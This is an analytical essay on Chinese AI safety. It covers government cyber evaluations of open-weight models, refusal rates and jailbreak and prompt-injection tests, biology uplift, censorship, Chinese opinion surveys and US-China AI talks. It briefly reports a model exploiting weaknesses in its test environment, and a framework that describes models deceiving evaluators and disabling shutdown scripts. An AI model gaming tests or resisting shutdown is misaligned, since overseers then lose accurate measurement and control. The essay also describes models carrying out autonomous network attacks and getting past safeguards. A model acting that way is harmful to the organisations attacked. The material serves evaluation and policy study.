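Foreign governments have concentrated on testing cyber skills, where they can score a model by whether its attack works. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wants to know how long defenders have before the abilities of the best closed models appear in models that anyone can download. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department, and so of a government competing with China over AI.

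AISI gave two Chinese models 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded beginner to work for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

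A harder test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven.

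The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network without human help if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulation had no defenders, no security tools and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is little evidence of how it would do against a well-protected bank. Kimi K3 was weaker than the best American models at developing attacks on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In 41 attempts, it never gained full control over what code the target would run, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

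Chinese models' lower prices reduce the American advantage somewhat. AISI estimated that one full run of the network attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts help only if the model can sometimes break into the target.

These figures measure capability. The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during their tests. They published this finding on 23 July 2026, and Moonshot released the model's weights four days later.

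### One model worked through

GLM-5.2's results show why capability and refusals have to be considered together. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, the set of Chrome flaws on which Kimi K3 also scored poorly. A model receives a known flaw and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. CAISI then checked for refusals on ten of the tasks and found none.

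In a simple calculation, the help an attacker can expect is the capability score multiplied by the share of tasks the model agrees to do. For GLM-5.2 this is 21.4 × 1, or 21.4. The American models scored higher, but CAISI had switched off their external safeguards to measure what they could do. The calculation can also show how often each of them would have to refuse in order to give an attacker no more help than GLM-5.2:

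| Model | ExploitBench score | Refusals needed to match GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | None |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 47% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 63% |

An American model that refused a third of these tasks would look safer than GLM-5.2 by refusal rate but would still be more useful to an attacker. If it refused nine-tenths, it would be much less useful than GLM-5.2 despite its greater skill. A weak model that refuses nothing may pose little danger until its developer improves it. GLM-5.3, the model whose weights Zhipu briefly held back, more than doubled GLM-5.2's score in Zhipu's own tests, so it would have to refuse more than half of such tasks to be no more dangerous than GLM-5.2.

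The calculation is only a rough guide because it assumes that a refusal holds and that the model is equally likely to refuse easy and difficult tasks. Ten tasks is also a very small sample. A model that refuses a quarter of the time would still refuse none of them in about one in 18 trials.

The wording of a request also matters. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 another 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when testers used published methods of getting round safeguards. But it helps with the same kind of work when the request looks like research. This is partly a real dilemma, because defenders also build attacks to prove that a flaw needs fixing.

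CAISI also found strengths in Zhipu's GLM-5.2. It tested whether hidden instructions in emails, calendar entries or documents could turn an agent against its user, and none of 31 publicly known attacks worked on the model. When attacks were tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the American ones. These results make it harder to dismiss the assessment as propaganda. So does CAISI's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2, which is only three points below the one Zhipu published. A later run by the two governments produced 24%, which is even closer to Zhipu's figure.

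### Help with biology

The biology results are more worrying in some ways, but also harder to interpret. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models did, but far more than the American models, and in greater detail. CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A confident wrong answer would therefore count as a failure of safeguards, even if it were useless to an attacker.

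Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro exceeded human benchmarks on some biology tests and might make it easier to solve laboratory problems or interpret DNA and protein sequences. The tests did not show that it could help with every stage of making a biological weapon. American models reached this level earlier. In Concordia AI's 2025 report, OpenAI's o4-mini was one of four models that beat human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In biology, the two countries' models seem to differ mainly in how readily they provide information.

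*Red Lines*, a June 2026 study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes a stronger claim about the danger. According to a Chinese translation on the business site Huxiu, it reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test, compared with a human average of 22.6%. R1 dates from January 2025, so newer Chinese models would probably score higher. But the danger also depends on how R1 would respond to someone who wanted to do harm, which the score does not show.

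CNAS writes for American policymakers and wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release, so it counts low prices and popularity as dangers. For instance, it notes that Chinese models can cost up to 17 times less than similar American ones and that foreign users may come to depend on them. These may be strategic problems for the United States, but they are not safety defects in the models. The introduction to the Chinese translation tells readers to approach the study critically, as an example of how American hawks think.

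### What a test score leaves out

Safeguard tests on an open-weight model measure the version its developer released. CAISI did not test versions with the refusal training removed, so it calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. A high refusal rate therefore protects against careless users and unskilled criminals but offers little protection against anyone who can modify the model.

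This also complicates comparisons between countries. CAISI tested the safeguards of American models with the companies' external filters switched on, as the public would use them. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them without added filters, as someone hosting them privately might. This fairly compares what an attacker can get, but it does not show which company trained its model more carefully. GLM-5.2 might have refused more requests on Zhipu's own service.

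Scores from different test sets can't be compared directly, even when the tests have the same purpose. In Concordia AI's 2025 report, 40% of models refused more than four-fifths of the harmful biology questions on SciKnowEval, but only 15% did so on SOSBench. The best comparisons give American and Chinese models the same tasks, as CAISI and AISI did for cyberattacks. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other dangers from those results.

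Capability tests can also miss what a model could do if its user put in more effort. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Concordia AI, however, caught V4 Pro looking up answers or exploiting weaknesses in the test environment, though it found few cases in which the model had actually used such a shortcut. Such cheating raises a model's capability score without improving the skill being tested.

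A poor safety score does not show whether the developer tried to make the model safe. Kimi K3 may have attempted cyberattacks because Moonshot did no relevant safety training, because the training failed, or because the company wanted the model to help security researchers. A regulator would need to respond differently in each case. A low score for dangerous skills is equally ambiguous, since it may result from a shortage of chips rather than from caution.

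Changes between versions are better evidence of effort. Concordia AI ran its tests on the April and August versions of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and found that safety had improved substantially in less than four months. Such a large improvement in so short a time suggests that someone at DeepSeek was working on safety, though some of it could have been accidental.

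## How strong is the case that China does not take AI safety seriously?

In September 2026, President Trump gave China as his reason not to support slowing AI down over cybersecurity and safety fears. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). Nathan Labenz, an American podcast host who spent two weeks in China that July, thinks this kind of reply ends about half of arguments over AI policy in the United States. Someone proposes a safety rule, and someone else answers that China doesn't care about safety and will never slow down, so any American limit would benefit China. Labenz calls this the "but China" endpoint in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*.

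People who say China does not take AI safety seriously can mean that nobody there discusses the dangers of AI, that the discussion is a show for foreigners, that "safety" there means political control, or that the Chinese system would handle an AI accident badly. The claim that nobody discusses the dangers is false, and the claim that the discussion is a show is mostly wrong. The claims about political control and accidents are much stronger, but even they don't show that the United States must do without safety rules of its own.

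### How Americans use the claim

Senior American officials mostly talk about who will win the AI race. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders invited Xue Lan and Zeng Yi to discuss AI risk on a panel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any country but the United States set the global standard, according to the newsletter Pekingnology. Bessent also attacked Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", Responsible Statecraft reported.

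In June Bessent said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Two days later Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the contest, according to Senator Jim Banks's office (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reports that John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, told a hearing on chip smuggling that "we cannot afford a future where Beijing dominates this technology".

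These remarks are about the danger of a Chinese lead. Someone could agree with all of them and still think that Chinese scientists worry about AI as much as American ones do. Policy analysts accuse China of carelessness more directly. In April 2025 the think tank CNAS (2025) wrote of China's "more dangerous AI safety culture", and argued that America's focus on catastrophic risk was counterproductive because it let China offer other countries a more positive vision of AI. In July 2026 NIPP (2026), an American security think tank, warned that AI regulations, especially those China proposes, would probably hurt the United States more than China.

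The argument has affected legislation. Before Trump returned to office, Responsible Statecraft reported that Steve Scalise, the Republican leader in the House, had ruled out supporting any meaningful AI regulation in order to protect American dominance. The investor Marc Andreessen described policymakers who favoured regulation until the conversation turned to China. In June 2025 Senator Chris Murphy wrote that the industry's warning about losing to China "feels correct on its face". But Murphy had also watched AI executives praise regulation on visits to Congress and then back away from it once Trump was in power, according to Axios (2025).

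The argument that America must not slow down because China is careless about AI safety depends on three claims: China would carry on while the United States slowed, the American safety measure would cause a long enough delay for China to catch up, and a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than whatever the measure prevents. China's attitude to safety matters for the first and third claims, but it doesn't affect how long a delay a particular measure would cause.

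Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities costs about $25 million. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1% to that cost. The post also cites people at AI laboratories who said that most of the burden would be complexity and staff.

However, the United States would probably lose its lead if it paused for as long as a year and China did not, because Chinese models are only four to seven months behind. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down, but said the United States could do so only to the extent that China would not catch up.

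In *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, the analyst James Pethokoukis (2026) defends the use of China as an argument. He asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company, not OpenAI, had surprised the world with a powerful AI model in late 2022. This thought experiment is a fair way to ask whether it matters who leads, but it does little to show that safety tests would change who leads. Alvin Wang Graylin, who interviewed Chinese developers at WAIC, restates the race argument in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* and calls it "complete BS".

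A refusal to slow down is also weak evidence that a government ignores safety, because the same test would imply that the United States doesn't take AI safety seriously either. Shortly before Trump and Xi met in September, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that both leaders seemed uninterested in the slowdown that American AI executives wanted.

### A quieter debate, but not an absent one

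China has nothing like the American AI safety movement, in which a few people with an unpopular idea can work on it for a decade if they persuade one rich donor to fund them. Labenz found no similar non-profits in China, where academics do the same work in universities as part of ordinary careers. He asked a professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues compared their estimates of the probability of doom over lunch. The professor said no, and asked whether Americans really did that.

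Chinese scientists have published papers, signed statements and given speeches about loss of control for years, even though campaigners like those in the United States are hard to find in China. Chinese readers also follow the foreign debate. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Duff (2026) examined how mainland Chinese media covered four Western essays that predict superintelligence within a few years. They included *AI 2027*, which imagines a race between the United States and China, and Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, which describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat.

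Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, found 61 articles and posts, and 85% of them summarised the essays without taking a side. He estimated that Chinese coverage of *AI 2027* and of Amodei's essay each reached more than a million readers. Discussions of Amodei's essay on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, had nearly 280,000 views. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner when the front of their car had already gone over a cliff.

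This coverage disproves the claim that nobody in China discusses the risks, but it does not show that many people are persuaded, since a neutral summary of an essay can reflect curiosity as much as concern. Most of the readers also already followed technology. State-affiliated outlets had little involvement, except for a state-owned news site that covered two of the essays and a state-backed think tank that discussed a third.

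Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it was a central theme of all four essays. A financial news service published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party. A headhunting firm changed "CCP" to "large state entities". Duff thinks editors probably made these changes without instructions from the state. Chinese readers could therefore learn that AI might escape human control, but were much less likely to read that their own government might use it to gain too much power.

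### "Control, not consent"

Censorship may also explain why China has so little public opposition to AI. The human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang argues in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate* (2026) that the debate is quiet because of "control, not consent". In the United States, digital rights groups, unions, environmental activists, parents and journalists all put pressure on AI companies. Since 2012 the Chinese government has crushed such independent organisations and imprisoned human rights lawyers. People can still complain online about a scam or a lost job, but few organisations can turn those complaints into a campaign.

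Wang's main example is Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University who criticised facial recognition on the Beijing subway in 2019. More recently, she warned that mass data surveillance and a proposed national internet identity system would greatly expand the state's control over people's lives. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account, and state media attacked her. Other academics who saw this had good reason to keep similar views to themselves.

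Censors have also removed less obviously political articles about AI, including calls for the government to allow foreign AI tools, questions about whether China was becoming an "AI island", and warnings that heavy use of AI would lower the quality of creative work. But Wang accepts that the state tolerates some criticism, particularly about jobs and fraud. People widely discussed a recent Chinese court ruling that a company could not legally fire an employee on the grounds that AI had taken over the job.

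Company founders have their own reasons to say little. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators and then largely disappeared from public view for years. More recently, the government barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while it investigated Meta's purchase of the firm. Wang thinks such cases have taught founders to leave the big questions about AI to the state. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, for instance, rarely gives interviews. His silence about catastrophic risk is therefore poor evidence that he has no opinion on it.

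Wang's argument works best for surveillance, censorship and state power. It works less well for loss of control, because none of Wang's examples of censorship involves a warning that AI might escape human control. Such warnings circulate freely, and Xi has given one himself. The state affects this part of the debate more indirectly, by leaving no room for independent groups that could demand a slowdown or publicly shame a company that breaks its promises. The lack of protest therefore doesn't show whether Chinese people are content with how AI is developing or secretly alarmed by it.

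### Is the discussion staged for foreigners?

The China Media Project doubts that China's leaders are sincere about AI safety. In late 2025 it argued that Beijing sees AI mainly as a way to raise China's global standing, and that appearing responsible helps with this. The best evidence is a commentary in which an official expert said the CAC's AI safety framework would "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and prepare the way for Chinese AI to expand abroad.

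The expert network CnAISDA also addresses a foreign audience. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that several months after its founding, the network had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Its founding document called for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. It also hosted a renewed version of the industry's safety pledge at WAIC in July 2025. DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, did not sign the new one.

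Some Chinese experts do write for foreigners. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua argues in English that AI risks cross borders and that China is open to dialogue about them. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao wants the subject on the agenda of any high-level meeting between the two countries. Such an article is meant to persuade Americans, so it reveals little about what Chinese officials say to one another.

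But most of the evidence does not fit the idea of a performance for foreigners. Logogram found that most of the statements by Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo were in Chinese on Chinese platforms. Many came from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them in English. This would be an extremely ineffective way to fool foreigners. The statements mainly influence Chinese people, for whom these scientists are among the most authoritative voices on the subject.

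Labenz found a similar case in July 2026, when he attended the launch of an AI safety centre at Tsinghua's College of AI. Several speakers said they wanted to match research hubs in Berkeley and London. He could find no English-language coverage of the event, only the university's announcement in Chinese. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University, Xi also raised the danger of losing control of technology at a Politburo study session in January 2026, six months before his speech to an international audience in Shanghai.

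Scientists who speak to a Chinese audience may still have foreign colleagues in mind. Logogram finds it plausible that some experts comment on AI safety largely to join "an ostensible global class of farsighted technical visionaries", and more likely when they came to the subject recently and have little of substance to say. By that standard, Huang's decade of writing and Zhou's large research programme seem better evidence of sincerity than a signature on a joint statement. Experts may also sometimes repeat a message that officials want to promote.

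Mixed motives matter less than they seem to, because safety tests are useful even if a company cares only about sales. A company that wants foreign customers to trust its model may pay for real tests, just as a toy exporter may test for lead. But it may do only what those customers can see, and stop if they lose interest. A safety measure that hurts its business at home is therefore better evidence of commitment than speeches are.

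### When "safety" means political control

The China Media Project's warning about the word *anquan* was a reply to Sheehan and to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Sheehan had argued that the term was starting to include international concerns, and Clark had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." The project's best evidence is the 2025 chatbot standard, which puts "core socialist values" first.

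A set of sample test questions shows what that means in practice. Vendors marketed the questions as a supplement to the standard, and an organisation that helped draft the standard also helped write them. The questions classify advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible forms of "terrorism and extremism". Even negative foreign opinion of China can count as a risk to national security.

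The China Media Project then asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1 named none and instead gave a statement about the government's work to protect traditional cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programmes but also praised government initiatives and stressed "national unity". By the standards of the test questions, GLM-4.5 and R1 were safer than Qwen3, even though neither gave a useful answer.

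Ten of the 17 companies that signed the industry's safety pledge in December 2024 had contributed to this standard. The China Media Project infers that they probably understood "safety" in the pledge in the same political sense. That inference is slightly too strong, because the pledge also mentions frontier safety research, which is unrelated to socialist values.

The CNAS study *Red Lines* makes the more sweeping claim that China's system for governing AI is "not about safety in the Western sense". It describes the system as a tool of political control, and argues that Chinese diplomats leave "AI safety" undefined abroad to hide the authoritarian meaning the term has at home.

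Political restrictions remain strong in newer models. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* describes a July 2026 test of Moonshot's Kimi K3, in which the model avoided questions about Xi, the Party and the events of 4 June 1989, but gave a direct and detailed assessment of Donald Trump. Deliberate censorship may not explain all of this contrast, because models may also pick up some political caution from the text they learn from. The report cites a study by Meta's Oversight Board in which ten leading models, including some from outside China, together refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries, compared with 14% for more permissive ones.

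A government can want political control and also fear dangerous AI. The latest TC260 framework describes models that deceive evaluators and disable shutdown scripts, which would be strange examples to choose if dissent were the only concern. An expert in the Stanford collection thinks that *shikong*, the term Xi used in Shanghai for loss of control, probably refers to AI systems that go wrong, but doubts that Xi was clearly talking about alignment. Labenz considers the cynical reading, that "loss of control" is really about social control, incomplete but not baseless.

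This version of the claim is largely right about China's binding rules but only partly right about what Chinese leaders fear. Heavy rules on political content can also leave serious gaps elsewhere. The China Media Project found that a simple trick OpenAI had long since blocked could make DeepSeek and Alibaba chatbots explain how to make weapons and drugs.

### What would happen after an accident?

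American critics also argue that the Chinese system is prone to disasters, whatever its scientists believe. An essay in Foreign Affairs (2023) warned that the rush to develop AI "would not be the first time Beijing’s desire to hasten progress invited disaster". Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers developed the argument in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024). They found an "outsized likelihood" that AI catastrophes would originate in China, citing the Party's efforts to speed up AI, its record of mismanaging crises, and its censorship of information about accidents.

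These problems could make one another worse. Pressure for quick results makes accidents more likely, and local officials with targets to meet may hide early signs of trouble. Censorship then makes it harder for other companies to learn from an accident. Hannah Kelley, who worked with Drexel on the argument, speaks of "state-induced disaster amnesia" in the *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*. She adds that public optimism about AI would not be dangerous by itself, but that it comes with a culture in which technological promise nearly always outweighs risk.

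Recent events support the claim about censorship. In July 2026, a dam breach at a Guangxi reservoir killed more than 26 people. HRIC reports that censors deleted posts asking how the dam could have failed a year after a costly safety upgrade, while state media wrote that "a gap appeared". After a light aircraft hit Beijing's tallest skyscraper, popular Chinese apps removed videos, photographs and keywords about the crash.

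An example more closely related to AI is a 2025 accident in Hunan, where a self-driving test car ran over two pedestrians, although China already had safety standards for such vehicles. The car belonged to Hello, a bicycle-sharing company that had moved into self-driving cars and planned to have 70,000 on the road by 2027. An industry insider said the company could not have gathered enough driving data in the six months since it was founded. The China Media Project cites the case as an example of commercial goals overriding safety. But it learned about the case from two Chinese news outlets, Caixin and Jiemian, so Chinese journalists can still report some accidents involving AI and question the company responsible.

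Censorship also does not always keep information from the people who need it most. After censors remove news of an accident from social media, regulators can still investigate it privately and then give orders to every company. Labenz reports that AI companies are in touch with the CAC weekly and sometimes daily. In 2026 the authorities issued a security warning about OpenClaw, a popular tool for building AI agents, within weeks of its sudden success. In 2023 the government delayed Chinese companies' chatbot launches for about six months while it wrote the rules. That delay shows that Beijing can slow its own industry, though the rules were mostly about content and no accident had occurred.

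Chinese officials may also be able to limit the damage from a dangerous open-weight model inside the country. Labenz thinks they could order cloud providers to stop running it, remove it from Chinese websites, and perhaps find hidden operators by their electricity use. "The Chinese internet does forget," he says. Other governments do not have this power, so the model would remain available everywhere else. Being able to remove a model at home may even make Chinese officials too relaxed about open releases.

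A bigger weakness in the CNAS argument is that evidence that China handles disasters badly does not show that catastrophes are especially likely to come from China. That would require a comparison with other countries. American laboratories have the most capable models and may reach new dangers first. Labenz remarks that if a person had done what OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have reportedly done, it would probably be a felony. Drexel and Withers could reply that Americans know about these incidents because the companies disclosed them, and that similar events in China might stay secret. Because of that possibility, the absence of reported Chinese incidents is not evidence for either side.

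The argument is stronger as a reason to worry about secrecy than as a forecast of where a catastrophe will begin. Most of its examples come from other industries or from public health, where the state had different incentives. An AI system that escaped its developers' control would threaten the Party's power, so national leaders would want to know about it quickly. It is less clear whether an engineer or a local official would dare to tell them.

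### What Chinese people tell pollsters

Opinion surveys offer a partial check on these public statements. In April 2024 researchers polled 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, China's two most prestigious, and published the results in China Brief's *Survey*. They recruited through online forums open only to current students and paid each participant 3 to 20 yuan.

A year earlier, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, run by Zeng Yi, gathered reactions to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter in *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023). By 4 April 2023, 566 people had answered its anonymous online questionnaire.

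The largest survey is by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to IT-Online.

| Survey | Question | Result in China |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2024 | Pause large-scale AI development worldwide for at least six months? | 35% for, 43% against |
| Students, 2024 | Will AI do more good than harm for society? | 80% agree, 7% disagree |
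| Students, 2024 | Should the Chinese government regulate AI? | 85% agree, 6% disagree |
| Students, 2024 | Could AI eventually threaten the human race? | 17% worried, 64% not |
| Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, 2023 | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months? | 27.4% in favour |
| Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, 2023 | Make an ethics, safety and governance framework mandatory for every large model used in social services? | 90.81% in favour |
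| KPMG and Melbourne, 2024–25 | Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | 69% say yes |

In the 2023 poll, another 5.65% wanted a six-month pause on all research into large AI models. If respondents could choose only one answer, about a third supported some kind of pause, close to the share of students a year later. Support was higher among Americans. In a 2023 YouGov poll that asked a similar question, 58% to 61% were in favour, depending on the wording, while in another American survey 51% were.

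The results suggest that Chinese respondents worry less about AI than Americans do but still want it regulated. Large majorities in both Chinese polls wanted rules and only about a third wanted a pause, which fits the government's own position quite well. The results also weaken the argument that optimism is a sign of carelessness, because many of the students who expected AI to do more good than harm must also have wanted the state to regulate it.

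The students' views on extinction were less unusual. They ranked AI that does not share human goals as the least likely of several causes of extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans also put AI last in a similar survey. But when the students ranked the risks of AI, existential risk received the second-most first-place votes, behind surveillance and loss of privacy (27%).

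Fear may have influenced some answers. The student survey was anonymous, but to be paid, participants had to give their IDs for WeChat, China's main messaging app, which can be used to identify them. The questions about government regulation and cooperation with the United States were the most politically sensitive, and the majority answers to both matched official policy. On cooperation, 61% of students disagreed that AI would be developed safely without such cooperation. Fear could also have made students less willing to support a pause, since the government wants AI to develop quickly. However, very frightened students would probably not have chosen surveillance as their greatest concern.

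Fear of answering honestly is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two countries. In the KPMG survey, only 35% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, according to The New York Times, compared with 69% in China. For fear to account for that gap, about half of the Chinese respondents who gave the optimistic answer would have to have hidden a different opinion, which seems too many for a fairly general question about technology. KPMG's summary of the Chinese results, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), also reports that only 10% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. An Ipsos survey from before ChatGPT found a similar gap, with 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans seeing more benefits than drawbacks.

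Experience with AI may be part of the reason. In KPMG's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), 93% of Chinese employees said they used AI at work, compared with a global average of 58%. Regular use may build trust, or people may use AI because they already trust it. Wang's point about censorship also applies here, since people can answer a survey honestly and still be optimistic partly because they have seen little criticism of AI.

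Online recruitment also tends to miss people who are old, poor or rarely online, and it attracts those who already care about the subject. In the 2023 poll, 92% of respondents had heard of giant AI models before they took part, which would be a surprisingly high share of the general public only four months after the release of ChatGPT. The student sample is even narrower and can't represent China as a whole, but it is useful because many future officials and engineers attend those two universities.

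None of these surveys shows what Chinese AI researchers as a profession think about catastrophic risk. The closest is another poll by Zeng's centre, which asked students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI", a term that covers both human-level AI and superintelligence. China Brief reports that 76% thought people could build it, but most did not expect it before 2050. The reported results cover feasibility and timing, not how many respondents would slow development to make it safer. The poll also dates from 2023, before Chinese laboratories had built reasoning models or capable agents. Survey evidence doesn't yet show whether Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen speak for most of their colleagues or for a well-connected minority.

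## What does the debate mean for talks between China and the United States?

American and Chinese officials held a formal meeting on AI risks in May 2024 and did not hold another until September 2026. Chinese concern about advanced AI grew considerably between the two meetings. The Politburo studied the subject, TC260 made preventing loss of control one of its principles, and Andrew Yao and other senior scientists signed the Shanghai Consensus. A livelier debate in China evidently does not lead to talks by itself, though it may affect what the two governments can agree on when they meet.

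### Geneva, Lima and a two-year gap

Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in San Francisco in 2023 to start a government dialogue on AI, and officials held the first session in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares that session to "setting up the table". Both sides accepted that AI brings opportunities and risks, but they issued no joint statement, started no joint project and wrote no rules. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on chips. The Chinese also wanted the United Nations to take the central role in setting global rules, which the Americans did not endorse.

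The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from technical ministries and the CAC. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks. If so, China's willingness to discuss AI may stem more from its policy towards the United States than from fear of AI.

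Biden and Xi went a little further in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that people must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. CCTV News reported that they also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. In mid-2026 the nuclear statement was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The statement still allows commanders to use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend targets, and a false alarm from such a system could lead a person to order a strike. It also gives neither side a way to check whether the other complies.

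The Geneva channel ended after Trump returned to office. The Asia Society blames its staffing, because generalist diplomats and White House officials ran it and no agency with real knowledge of frontier models had a stake in keeping it going. That probably made the channel easier to drop, but Geopolitechs also describes the new administration as lukewarm about AI safety talks and much more interested in chip controls. Better staffing would not have kept the talks going, because the president did not want them.

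### The talks restart in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later the Chinese foreign ministry said the two presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. The White House made no formal announcement. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to put on guardrails while the two countries were competing, but added that "we want to have some guardrails".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, promising a "protocol" on best practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. He counted the AI talks among the summit's three most important achievements and expected them to begin within four to eight weeks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had called for a "race to the top"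 on safety, which left room for a wider agenda. But the leaders signed nothing on guardrails (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

The talks took about four months to begin. In early September, Reuters reported that Bessent would lead them for the United States and that they would be the first formal AI talks of Trump's second term, according to Chinese Press (2026), a Chinese-Canadian news site. Phoenix Television (2026) reported that when China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, was asked to confirm the plan, she said only that the two sides were in contact about AI.

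The session took place later that month, during the eighth round of trade consultations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) carries the Chinese commerce ministry's account. The ministry listed tariff cuts, new trade and investment councils and an extended trade arrangement among the subjects of the talks. It covered AI in only one sentence, saying that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, without mentioning an agenda or a result.

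The two governments went further during Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later, agreeing to establish a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CBS reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. The published agreement does not limit what either country may develop, and Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

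### What the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Trump then told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Without a definition, the agreement does not oblige either government to do anything.

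Bessent described a more specific result the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026, republished from Reuters). This would extend the Lima understanding well beyond nuclear weapons. But Bessent said at one point that the pledge covers "any military decisions" and at another that it covers only the launch of a "major military operation". The narrower version would still let a drone choose and attack a single target by itself. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the pledge would work.

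Human involvement also does not guarantee good judgement. CCTV News retells a CNN report from September about an American patrol that prepared to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying nuclear material. An analyst had used a chatbot that misidentified the cargo. Just before the operation, an officer checked the report again and found the error. People were involved throughout, but the boarding was prevented because this officer had the time and inclination to doubt the chatbot.

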